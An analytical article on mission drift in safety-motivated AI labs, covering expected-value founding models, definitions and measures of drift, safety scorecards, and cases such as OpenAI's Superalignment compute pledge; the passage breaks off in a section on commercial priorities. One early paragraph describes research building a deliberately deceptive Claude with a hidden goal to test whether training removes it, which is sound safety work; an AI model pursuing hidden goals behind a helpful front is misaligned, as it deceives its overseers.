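# Degrees of mission drift in the decision to found a safety-motivated AI lab

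## The decision to found a safety-motivated AI lab

A safety-motivated AI lab is founded by people who believe advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and who build it themselves because they think doing so lowers the danger. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are the best-known examples, though they fit the description to differing extents. Such a lab needs money, staff and usually customers, and pursuing these can pull it away from its founders' purpose, which is usually called mission drift. If the lab drifts far enough, its founders will have added another competitor to a race they meant to make safer. Anyone deciding whether to start one therefore has to weigh the good it would do if it kept to its mission against the harm it would do if it drifted, without knowing which will happen.

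### The labs and their founders' reasons

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. TIME described its mission as developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) and using it to solve humanity's problems. Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he had worried about AGI safety well before DeepMind existed. Hassabis hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best developers into a single team, somewhat like the Manhattan Project, according to a 2026 review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company.

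OpenAI's launch in December 2015 ended any prospect of a single team. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, made it a non-profit, with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) said that having no financial obligations would let its researchers focus on benefiting people, and that the world would need a leading institution that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release with a hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the text on OpenAI's own site omits the word "safely".

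Anthropic followed in 2021. All seven of its co-founders had worked at OpenAI, and they told Vox that they left to build a safety-first company from the ground up. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, the company's only aim is to safely develop "superintelligence", meaning AI systems smarter than humans. Safe Superintelligence Inc. promises investors and staff a business model that shields safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

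The fullest argument that people who fear AI should build it is based on the needs of safety research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) holds that researchers need "frontier" models, the most capable ones at a given time. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety techniques work only on large models, and researchers also need to see how a technique behaves as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models. On this view, paid access to somebody else's system is not enough, because the work involves retraining models and examining their internal computations.

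In 2023, Vox watched Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, plan a deliberately deceptive version of the company's model, Claude. The model would have a public goal, such as answering helpfully, and a hidden goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether the standard method of correcting models, further training guided by human ratings, would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Vox that access to frontier models was the bottleneck for safety research generally. *The Checklist*, a planning essay written from inside Anthropic, likewise says that the company's safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology.

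As Vox pointed out, the belief that a safety-motivated lab must build frontier models is convenient for people who are raising billions of dollars. It may still be true, but it depends on the claim that smaller models are inadequate for safety research. Anthropic's essay gives reasons for that claim but no measurement of how much research needs frontier models.

A second benefit is influence. Whoever runs a leading lab decides what it releases and with what precautions. OpenAI's founders wanted a public-spirited institution to be in that position when human-level AI came within reach. Anthropic adds that a lab can learn to put new safety research into real systems quickly, a skill that an outside institute has little chance to acquire. If AI safety proves insoluble, the company sees its role as collecting the evidence and raising the alarm. People might well take a warning more seriously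 from a firm that stands to lose by it than from an outsider.

The founders also hope to set an example. Anthropic writes about finding safe training methods and spreading them, and it suggests that if safety research makes models more valuable, other developers will have a commercial reason to invest in it. Legg makes a comparable claim for DeepMind. Around 2013, the company's first safety hire would agree to work on safety only part-time, because he feared that dropping his other research would hurt his career. Legg thinks DeepMind's years of published safety papers gave the subject some credibility. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a critical note on the company's essay, objects that it never explains why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. The objection is fair, because an example does good only if rivals follow it, and founders have less control over their rivals than over their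 own research.

### Entry cost

Founding a lab also does harm, even if the lab stays faithful to its mission, mainly by making AI development faster and more competitive. This harm is the entry cost. A new frontier lab trains powerful models, draws investment into the field and gives existing labs another competitor. Safe Superintelligence Inc. plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so it would do some of this harm even if it followed its founding statement perfectly.

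Anthropic concedes the problem in its essay and describes some precautions. It generally does not publish research meant to make models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, chose to use it for safety research, and began to deploy it only once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. Such restraint may not be enough. According to the *Book review*, Mallaby writes in his history that OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. If that is right, Anthropic's mere existence sped up a rival while Anthropic was holding back its own model. The account is second-hand, and OpenAI might have released ChatGPT soon afterwards anyway, so it illustrates how entry cost arises but gives little idea of how large it is.

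When asked about DeepMind's net effect on safety and capabilities, Legg was unsure. He thought the company had accelerated capabilities, and he mentioned that AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, had changed people's minds about AI. But other people created ImageNet, an image-recognition project that attracted a great deal of investment, and he thought many of DeepMind's advances would have come before too long without the company. Legg has an obvious interest in a small estimate of how much DeepMind accelerated capabilities. Still, the effect is hard to estimate, because doing so means comparing the world with the lab to a world nobody has observed.

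### Expected value and the ex ante standpoint

Expected value is the standard tool for decisions like this. To calculate it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A ticket with a one in four chance of paying £20 has an expected value of £5, so it is worth buying at £3, at least for someone who can afford to lose £3. In the founding decision, an outcome's value is how much better or worse the world becomes than if the lab were not founded. Not founding therefore has a value of zero, and founding is worthwhile if its expected value is above zero. The units are arbitrary because only the proportions between the values affect the answer.

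The calculation is ex ante, meaning that it depends only on what could be known when the decision was made. The ticket was a good buy at £3 even if it loses. Likewise, a lab's later drift does not by itself prove that its founders chose badly, and founding it may have been reckless even if it stays loyal to its mission.

Founders of later labs could know more about the risk of mission drift. DeepMind's founders in 2010 had no earlier AGI company to learn from. OpenAI's founders could see that DeepMind had sold itself to Google in 2014, after money became tight. By 2021, Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and seen it create a for-profit subsidiary. An estimate of the risk that was reasonable in 2010 could therefore have been careless by 2021.

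### The binary model

The simplest founding calculation allows for two outcomes. Either the lab stays loyal to its purpose or it abandons it, where abandonment means that safety no longer changes any decision that would cost the lab something. Let p be the probability of abandonment, and write V(loyal) and V(abandoned) for the values of the two outcomes. Then

EV = (1 − p) × V(loyal) + p × V(abandoned).

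Both values include the entry cost, because the founders incur it whether or not the lab stays loyal to its mission. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the entry cost is 3 units and that a loyal lab does 13 units of good through its research, influence and example. V(loyal) is then +10. If an abandoned lab does 7 units of harm on top of the entry cost, V(abandoned) is −10. Abandonment could be worse than wasted effort because a lab that gives up its purpose can keep much of the talent and money that the purpose attracted. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025), in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, observe that OpenAI's non-profit mission helped it recruit leading researchers before profit-seeking increasingly sidelined that mission.

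With these values, a 30% chance of abandonment gives an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4, and the lab is worth founding. At 60% the result is 4 − 6 = −2, and it is not. Somewhere between lies a break-even probability, p*, at which founding and not founding come out equal. To find it, set the expected value to zero and collect the terms in p:

V(loyal) − p* × (V(loyal) − V(abandoned)) = 0

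p* = V(loyal) / (V(loyal) − V(abandoned)).

For values of +10 and −10, the break-even probability is 10 / 20, or 50%, so founders should go ahead only if they put the chance of abandonment below one half. If abandonment is three times as bad, at −30, the break-even probability drops to 10 / 40, or 25%. If abandonment is nearly harmless, at −2, it rises to about 83%. The formula applies only when loyalty has a positive value and abandonment a negative one. If both values are positive, founding is right at any p, and if both are negative, it is wrong at any p.

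Raising the entry cost from 3 to 7 lowers both values by 4, to +6 and −14. The gap between them is still 20, so the break-even probability becomes 6 / 20, or 30%. Each further unit of entry cost lowers it by five percentage points, and at an entry cost of 13 even a lab certain to remain loyal would do no net good. Founders who think carefully about their own trustworthiness but little about the race they are joining may therefore estimate p about right and still make the wrong decision.

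Founders can also try to lower p, as OpenAI did with its non-profit form. Anthropic created a trust, whose members hold no equity in the company, and gave it the eventual right to elect three of five directors. Matuschak doubts that intentions are enough, because founders, funders, employees and the organisation itself all face strong incentives to accelerate. He wants anyone who claims they will resist these incentives to justify that claim at length. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the pull between safety and advancing AI one of the company's "central tensions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Because prospective founders want to found the lab, they are poorly placed to estimate p without bias.

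Even if they manage it, there is still a difficulty with what p is the probability of. Anthropic's essay treats the difficulty of making AI safe as a spectrum from very easy to impossible, and describes what the company would do in different parts of it. The binary model can accommodate this spectrum, since V(loyal) may be an average over easy worlds and hard ones. But it does not allow for a similar spectrum in the lab's own conduct, because it assigns the same value to every lab that falls short of its mission, whether the lab has weakened one promise under pressure or stopped caring about safety altogether.

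Suppose founders believe their lab has a 30% chance of staying fully loyal to its purpose, a 20% chance of abandoning it, and a 50% chance of drifting partway, with some commitments weakened and others kept at real sacrifice. If they count every shortfall as abandonment, p is 70% and the expected value is 3 − 7 = −4. If they count only outright abandonment, p is 20% and the expected value is 8 − 2 = +6. The advice reverses even though the founders have learned nothing new, because the first calculation values a partly drifted lab at −10 and the second values it at +10. The founders may believe neither figure. How does the decision to found a lab change when a partly drifted lab has its own value?

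## What counts as mission drift and how its degree is measured

Before founders can put a value on a partly drifted lab, they need to know what mission drift is and how to measure it. Organisational researchers have worked on both questions, mostly for social enterprises, which are businesses set up to solve social problems. They disagree about the definition, and the disagreement matters for a lab that earns money in the name of safety.

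### Image and purpose

In *Anchors Aweigh*, Grimes, Williams and Zhao define mission drift as a perceived discontinuity between an organisation's actions and its image, which is what outsiders take to be central and distinctive about it. The actions vary in how coordinated they are, which depends on how far leaders design and oversee them, and in whether they affect the organisation's core (what it offers, whom it serves, how it attracts resources) or its periphery, such as suppliers and administration.

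Grimes and colleagues expect audiences to see a coordinated departure as more authentic than an uncoordinated one, because they read it as an intended extension of the organisation's identity. Their example is Google's moves into robotics and biotechnology. They also expect a change to the core of the business to look more responsive to a changing world than a change at its edges. If they are right, a deliberate change to the core may hurt an organisation's reputation less than a string of small unplanned ones. The article illustrates these theoretical propositions with selected cases but does not test them on data.

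Founders weighing harm against benefit need to define mission drift by what the lab does, as a departure from its founding purpose, whether or not anyone notices. A definition based on outsiders' expectations may suit a theory of reputation, but it can classify the same conduct differently. Suppose a lab believes that commercial success serves safety because sales pay for frontier models and research on them. Under the expectations definition, its sales drive is drift if outsiders know it as a cautious research institute, but not if it announced its commercial plans at the start. The lab could therefore reduce its drift by lowering expectations, and if it neglected safety in secret, it would not be drifting until somebody found out.

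This definition assumes that the purpose is clear enough to depart from. *Anchors Aweigh?* (Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz, 2020), a reply to the earlier article, points out that almost all organisations have several objectives. Drift is fairly easy to recognise in an organisation with a single mission. If an organisation pursues different missions in separate units, one group may welcome a change that another considers a betrayal. If it integrates its missions, there is "no clear referent for assessing drift". In the paper's example, a nanotechnology start-up that increases its scientific research may be drifting away from commerce, or it may be investing in knowledge that it will later sell.

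If a lab believes that commercial success serves safety, rising sales alone don't show that it has drifted. The lab's claim that sales serve the mission isn't evidence against drift either, because it could make that claim whatever it sold. Observers can check whether sales do serve safety. If revenue pays for safety research, that research should grow when revenue does. If a strong market position influences rivals, there should be cases of rivals following the lab's example. If sales turn out not to serve safety, the lab's plan was mistaken, and if the lab keeps selling as before once this is clear, it has drifted.

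The two groups of researchers also disagree about intention. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues cite evidence that audiences punish clear, deliberate departures more harshly than accidental ones. They describe how the Nobel laureate Muhammad Yunus criticised microfinance organisations for mission drift when many of them chose for-profit status. They say the criticism receded once defenders argued that microfinance needed public capital to reach enough poor people. AI labs that raise billions of dollars can make much the same argument about safety, but its success in quietening critics of microfinance does not show that it was true of microfinance, let alone of AI.

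### Drift, strategic change, revision and failure

Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also complain that the earlier article blurs the line between drift and strategic change. Previous researchers had reserved "drift" for a slow, unintentional process that people often recognise only afterwards. This usage is too narrow for the founding decision, because it leaves out a board that knowingly gives up a safety rule to win a contract. Founders have at least as much reason to fear that as gradual change.

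Drift differs from strategic change in that the lab no longer serves its original purpose. A lab that stops publishing papers and starts advising governments, because advice turns out to reduce the danger more, has changed its strategy but has not drifted. Honest revision corrects a plan that rested on a mistaken belief. A lab may also fail without drifting if it pursues its purpose faithfully but finds no useful safety technique. Failure can do as much harm as drift, but it is remedied by better research, while drift requires better control over the people who run the lab.

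When a change is hard to classify, it helps to ask whether the founders would have approved it if they had known the new facts but not felt the new incentives. Suppose a lab promises to publish all its research, then withholds some of it after discovering that it would help people build weapons. The founders would very probably have agreed, so this is revision. Now suppose the lab promised twelve weeks of safety testing before each release and cuts them to two when a rival launches a competing product. The launch is a new fact, but the prospect of losing customers is a new incentive, and managers under pressure will tend to describe the incentive as if it were a fact. Founders with no stake in the lab's income might still accept shorter testing if the rival's product were more dangerous and their lab's product would displace it, but they would be very unlikely to accept it to rescue a funding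 round.

Asking what the founders would have agreed to can also give a rough measure of the degree of drift. If the lab cut testing from twelve weeks to two, but the founders would have accepted eight because better tools had made testing faster, then four of the ten weeks cut are revision and six are drift.

The test has weaknesses. Founders disagree with one another, and those who still run the lab now feel the incentives they are supposed to set aside. What they wrote before the money arrived is better evidence of their intentions than what they remember. A change they would have approved of can still be unwise, since founders can be wrong about safety from the start. The test identifies drift but does not measure how much good or harm the drift does.

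### Loan size in microfinance

Microfinance, the practice of making small loans to poor people, shows how a reasonable measure of drift can mislead. According to Grimes and colleagues, the economists Armendáriz and Szafarz argued in 2009 that microfinance lenders drift by making larger loans, which shifts them towards wealthier clients. Average loan size is a convenient measure of this drift because every lender can calculate it from its accounts and poor people generally borrow little.

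But loans can grow for other reasons. Take an invented lender with 1,000 poor clients who borrow $100 each. Its average loan could rise to $280 in any of these ways:

| What the lender does | Loans | Average loan | Original clients still served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces 200 poor clients with better-off ones | 800 at $100, 200 at $1,000 | $280 | 800 |
| Keeps every poor client and adds 250 better-off ones | 1,000 at $100, 250 at $1,000 | $280 | 1,000 |
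| Keeps the same clients, whose businesses have grown | 1,000 at $280 | $280 | 1,000 |

Only the lender that drops 200 poor clients has plainly drifted. The lender that adds 250 better-off clients may be practising cross-subsidy, using the profit on large loans to cover the cost of small ones. The lender whose clients have grown richer has done what it set out to do. An evaluator cannot distinguish these cases by average loan size. Counting the poor clients each lender still serves is enough to identify the first case, but the evaluator must check the accounts to see whether profit on the large loans supports the small ones.

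A lab's revenue can be interpreted in the same ways. Suppose a lab grows from 100 employees, 40 of whom work on safety, to 1,000 employees, 150 of whom do. The safety share has fallen from 40% to 15%, but the number of safety staff has nearly quadrupled. If safety research mainly produces knowledge that anyone can use, the number matters more, and the growth resembles cross-subsidy. If each new model needs its own safety work before release, the share may matter more, because the other 850 employees are producing models that the 150 must examine.

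A lab that defends its sales as cross-subsidy has to show more than a lender does. A large loan to a prosperous shopkeeper does little direct harm to the poor, but the product that pays for a lab's safety research may itself add to the danger. The lab therefore has to show both that money from sales reaches safety work and that the safety work does more good than the sales do harm.

### Mixed aims as a matter of degree

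Researchers call an organisation that combines social and commercial aims a hybrid. For a long time they mostly sorted organisations into social, commercial and hybrid, much as the binary model sorts labs into those loyal to their mission and those that have abandoned it. Shepherd, Williams and Zhao report in *A Framework for Exploring the Degree of Hybridity in Entrepreneurship* that Battilana, Besharov and Mitzinneck called for treating hybridity as a matter of degree in a 2017 review. The simplest version is a scale from purely social to purely economic aims.

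Shepherd and colleagues think a single scale loses too much, because it puts an organisation that cares strongly about both aims at the same point as one that cares weakly about both. They therefore separate the relative weight of the aims from the intensity with which the organisation holds each. A company that gives 90% of its attention and resources to profit and 10% to social goals has an unbalanced mix. A Kenyan coffee venture strongly committed to both farmers' incomes and rapid growth has a balanced and intense mix. A neighbourhood restaurant that hopes to earn a living and employ a few former prisoners may be just as balanced but far less intense.

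The distinction is useful for labs. Suppose a lab starts with scores of 8 out of ten for commitment to safety and 4 for commercial drive, so that safety makes up two thirds of the total. Safety's share drops to one half if commercial drive rises to 8 while safety stays the same, or if safety falls to 4 while commercial drive stays the same. The lab has become less committed to safety only in the second case, but a measure of relative weight alone would count both as equal drift. In the first case, the lab's new commercial ambitions may weaken its commitment to safety later, which is a reason to watch it, but predicted drift should not be counted as drift that has already happened.

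The degree of hybridity also differs from the degree of drift because it describes an organisation's balance between mission and profit at a given time, not how far that balance has moved since the founding. A lab founded wholly for safety that now weighs safety and profit equally has drifted a long way, but a company that promised that balance from the outset has not drifted. Shepherd and colleagues offer a framework for future research but no instrument for measuring real organisations, so figures for AI labs have to come from elsewhere.

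### Scorecards for AI labs

The best-known figures come from the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, judging each company against an absolute standard and weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. An A counts as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0.

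Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. No company got more than a D+ on existential safety, which concerns preparation for extreme risks from future systems. The table compares the leading companies' results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published seven months earlier.

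| Domain | Anthropic, Dec 2025 → July 2026 | OpenAI, Dec 2025 → July 2026 | Google DeepMind, Dec 2025 → July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B → C+ | B → C+ | C+ → C+ |
| Current harms | C+ → B- | C- → C | C → C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ → B- | C+ → C+ | C+ → C |
| Existential safety | D → D+ | D → D+ | D → D |
| Governance and accountability | B- → B | C+ → C | C- → C- |
| Information sharing | A- → B+ | B → B- | C → B- |
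| Overall score | 2.67 → 2.66 | 2.31 → 2.28 | 2.08 → 2.01 |

Anthropic's overall score hardly changed, although its grades rose in four of the six domains and fell in the other two. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, but this crossed a grade boundary and lowered its grade from a C+ to a C.

Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), so its three latest scores are within 0.03 of one another. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 in a year. DeepSeek's conduct is unlikely to have improved and worsened so quickly, and some of the movement probably comes from the grading. Between December and July, the number of experts fell from eight to seven and the number of indicators rose from 35 to 37. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, both fall under current harms.

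These scores also differ from degrees of drift because the index measures how good a company's safety practices are, while drift is how far they have departed from its founding purpose. A company that never claimed to put safety first can score an F without having drifted, and a safety-motivated lab can improve its written safety framework while giving up the promise that mattered most to its founders. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause development when their models approach dangerous thresholds. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks went up. The two need not conflict, because the experts also credited the company with the most detailed framework and with provision for outside review, and a domain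 grade covers all of these together.

A scorecard measures drift more closely if it starts from what companies promised. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) took eight commitments that AI companies made to the United States government, most of them in 2023, and divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched 16 companies' own public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that each company had kept its promises. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of them scored zero.

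Wang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no indicators may leave out valuable information. They chose this format partly to reduce subjective judgement, and adding up 30 indicators still gives a graded result. OpenAI's 83.3%, for example, is what a company would get for meeting 25 of them. But commitments with more indicators count for more. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 and the security of model weights for three, so on a simple count a company could leave its weights completely unprotected and still score 90%.

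### Averages and weakest scores

That gap between 90% and zero raises the general question of how to combine scores. Suppose three hypothetical labs made the same three commitments, and an assessor scores each lab on each commitment from 0 (abandoned) to 10 (fully kept).

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Publishing safety research | 10 | 6 | 6 |
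| Securing model weights | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Average score | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Lab A is the most loyal and Lab C the least when the labs are ranked by average score. Ranking them by lowest score puts Lab B first, Lab C second and Lab A last. On a scale of drift, d, from 0 for a loyal lab to 1 for one that has abandoned its mission, the same evidence gives Lab A a drift of 0.3 using its average score or 0.8 using its lowest.

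The right rule depends on whether strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Published safety research may help people even if the lab that produced it is careless elsewhere, which favours averaging. But if a thief can copy Lab A's model and strip out its safeguards, careful testing before release loses much of its value, and the lowest score is a better guide. A compromise is the geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores. A very low score reduces it more than it would reduce the average, but the other scores still count. Lab B then gets 6.0, Lab A about 5.6 and Lab C about 4.9, a different ranking from those the other two rules give.

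A lab can raise its average score by doing well on many easy things. Its lowest score can depend on a single misjudged grade, and it tends to fall as an assessor divides conduct into more categories, because each added category is another chance of a bad grade. The choice between the average and the lowest score affects how real labs compare. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 in the Future of Life Institute's overall scores, but both companies' lowest domain grade is a D+ for existential safety.

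### Promises, conduct and cost

Outsiders can grade only what they can see. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, that it has to assume their official reports are truthful, and that it cannot assess how well they protect model weights because they rarely disclose this. In the study of the White House commitments, a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't publish what it did. Wang and colleagues note that a company might have good security reasons for not disclosing its work. Outsiders will therefore underrate a careful but secretive lab and overrate one that keeps publishing good policies after it has quietly stopped following them, at least until an employee or a journalist reveals the difference.

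Some scorecards deliberately measure promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria to assess what the published safety frameworks of 12 companies commit them to do. This is useful because a vague promise is easy to keep, but it doesn't show whether companies keep their promises. The Future of Life Institute's experts found a gap between policy and practice in Meta's treatment of whistleblowers. They thought the company's policy was reasonable on paper, but marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person to criticise the company.

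The graders also have their own views. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models for others to modify. This complaint is fair when Mistral is compared with its rivals, but it is weaker when a company is compared with its own past, provided that the graders and their standards stay much the same.

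Founders would learn more from a record of decisions in which safety and money conflicted, since these give the strongest evidence about d. Publishing a policy or answering a survey requires little sacrifice. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract for refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In the index, Anthropic received a B- for current harms, a category in which military use is one of nine indicators, and that grade does not show what the refusal cost.

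## Four kinds of drift in the record of AI labs

AI labs have made many decisions of this sort. The best-documented ones concern how much a lab spends on safety, how it tests and releases its models, how much power it gives investors, and whether it keeps the promises it once treated as central. Most of the public evidence is about OpenAI and Anthropic, and much more of it is about OpenAI, which is older, went through a three-week trial over its origins, and lost many employees who then spoke to journalists. Some of the contrast between the two companies may therefore come from how much outsiders know about each.

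### Safety spending

A lab drifts in its spending when safety gets less money, staff or computing power (compute) than the founders would have thought acceptable. Compute is especially revealing because research on large models uses a great deal of it, and a chip in use for safety research cannot train or run a product at the same time.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it was dedicating 20% of the compute it had secured so far to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would try to solve the problem within four years. In the same post, OpenAI warned that such systems could lead to human extinction.

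Ten months later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised amount, according to about six people familiar with its work. OpenAI's leaders reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and between reviews they routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

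Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman with Sutskever's support and then had to take him back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that is right, OpenAI may never have had a serious plan to deliver what it promised. But if the shortage came mainly after November, the team suffered because Sutskever, who had argued for its share, had lost his influence.

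Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. In 2026, the technology news site Tech Brew reported that, according to a New Yorker investigation, the team had received about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

The pledge was so vague that even these figures are hard to judge. Suppose that OpenAI's compute in July 2023 was enough for 100 units of work a year. Over four years, 20% a year would come to 80 units, while 5% a year would come to 20. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned which of these the company meant, or whether it might get 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. A share of 1% to 2% falls short of the first two readings but is compatible with the last. OpenAI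 closed the team after less than a year, so the team could not receive the larger share later.

The promise should also have become easier to keep as OpenAI grew, because it covered only the compute secured by July 2023. If the company's total compute later increased tenfold, the promised fifth would be 2% of the new total.

OpenAI maintains that it has not broken its promise. Its original 2023 post said it expected "many teams to contribute", so the Superalignment team did not have to receive the full 20% itself. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that in the summer of 2024 the company told five senators it would continue to uphold its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. But "safety-related research" is a much wider category than controlling systems smarter than people. The 2023 post described the new team's work as an addition to existing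 work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI counted that existing work towards the 20%, it could meet the target without doing what it had announced.

In a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, the senators asked what percentage OpenAI was spending on safety if it did not intend to honour the 20% commitment. OpenAI would settle most of the dispute by regularly publishing a figure and explaining clearly what it included.

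Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also defended a change of approach in a reply to Leike that Kahn quotes. They put more weight on testing models under development than on working out in theory how to make later ones safe. If a lab made that choice sincerely, it would count as strategic change. But that choice does not explain why OpenAI's leaders turned down the team's requests while the pledge was still in force and the team was officially the company's main effort on the problem.

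If Kahn's sources are right, the shortfall was large, because OpenAI had promised a specific amount of compute to address the gravest danger it could describe. OpenAI could have restored the compute in any quarter, but the researchers were harder to replace. Fortune (2024) named eight others who left OpenAI that year, including John Schulman, a co-founder. Schulman went to Anthropic, so the field lost less than OpenAI did.

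A second closure is much weaker evidence of drift. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but seven people are a small part of a large company. Whether the closure was drift depends on what work stopped when they moved. The reporter disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, which is a reason to be careful with the story's tone but not to doubt that the team closed.

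### Release norms

When labs release a model, they follow customs as well as rules in deciding how long to test it, who may use it first, and what to publish about its dangers. Rushed tests and missing safety reports are signs of drift. Secrecy is a more ambiguous sign, because a lab may publish less out of caution.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing English, but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released progressively larger versions over the following months, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and GPT-2 does look harmless beside later models. But the staged release gave OpenAI a chance to notice trouble while it could still withhold the full model.

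Holding back GPT-2 was also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's founding commitment to openness. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the mission statements in the non-profit's annual tax filings. In the first, for 2016, OpenAI said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It left this out of the filing for 2018. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and details of its training from the technical report, citing both competition and safety.

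Those reasons can support the same decision, so it helps to look at what a lab withholds. Keeping model weights or training methods secret can stop criminals and careless rivals from copying a dangerous system. Keeping test results secret mostly protects the lab from embarrassment, except where the details would help people get round its safeguards. A lab that guards its weights and publishes its test results has given up some openness for the sake of safety, but a lab that withholds both has more to justify.

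AI labs drew complaints in 2025 about both testing and documentation. The Financial Times reported in April that OpenAI had cut testers' time from months to days. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to more efficient methods, including automated tests. Greater efficiency could justify less testing time, but automation helps most with dangers the lab already knows how to look for. Testers may need weeks of trial and error to find the others.

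In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report on tests and risks that usually accompanies a new model. OpenAI decided for itself which models counted as frontier models, and it said that GPT-4.1 was not one and did not need a card. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, describing it as experimental, but published its equivalent report some weeks later, so people were using the model before they could read about its risks. Neither lapse was necessarily dangerous, since a model slightly better than its predecessor may add little risk. A lab can easily publish its next report on time, but people will already have relied on the earlier model without the information.

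Anthropic has also loosened its testing schedule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) (RSP) sets out the safeguards that its models require as they grow more capable. The policy's change history records that in October 2024 the company began requiring a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a model, instead of three. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced staff to run frequent tests when they could have been designing more thorough ones. This is a good reason if the tests did become more thorough, but the longer interval also allows a model to change more before anyone checks it.

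By 2026, lawmakers wanted documents about what had gone wrong at labs as well as what the labs had tested. In July, OpenAI disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and Representative Greg Casar asked the company for its logs. In a letter of 2 September, he called its reply "insufficient" because the logs were missing (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). He also wrote that the reply revealed significant security errors, so OpenAI had disclosed some unflattering facts. Logs may contain information useful to attackers, and refusing to hand them over is not by itself drift.

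### Commercial priorities

Founders who expect to need outside money can try to limit what investors may earn or decide. A lab gives in to commercial pressure when it removes those limits, or when it lets an investor overrule a safety commitment.

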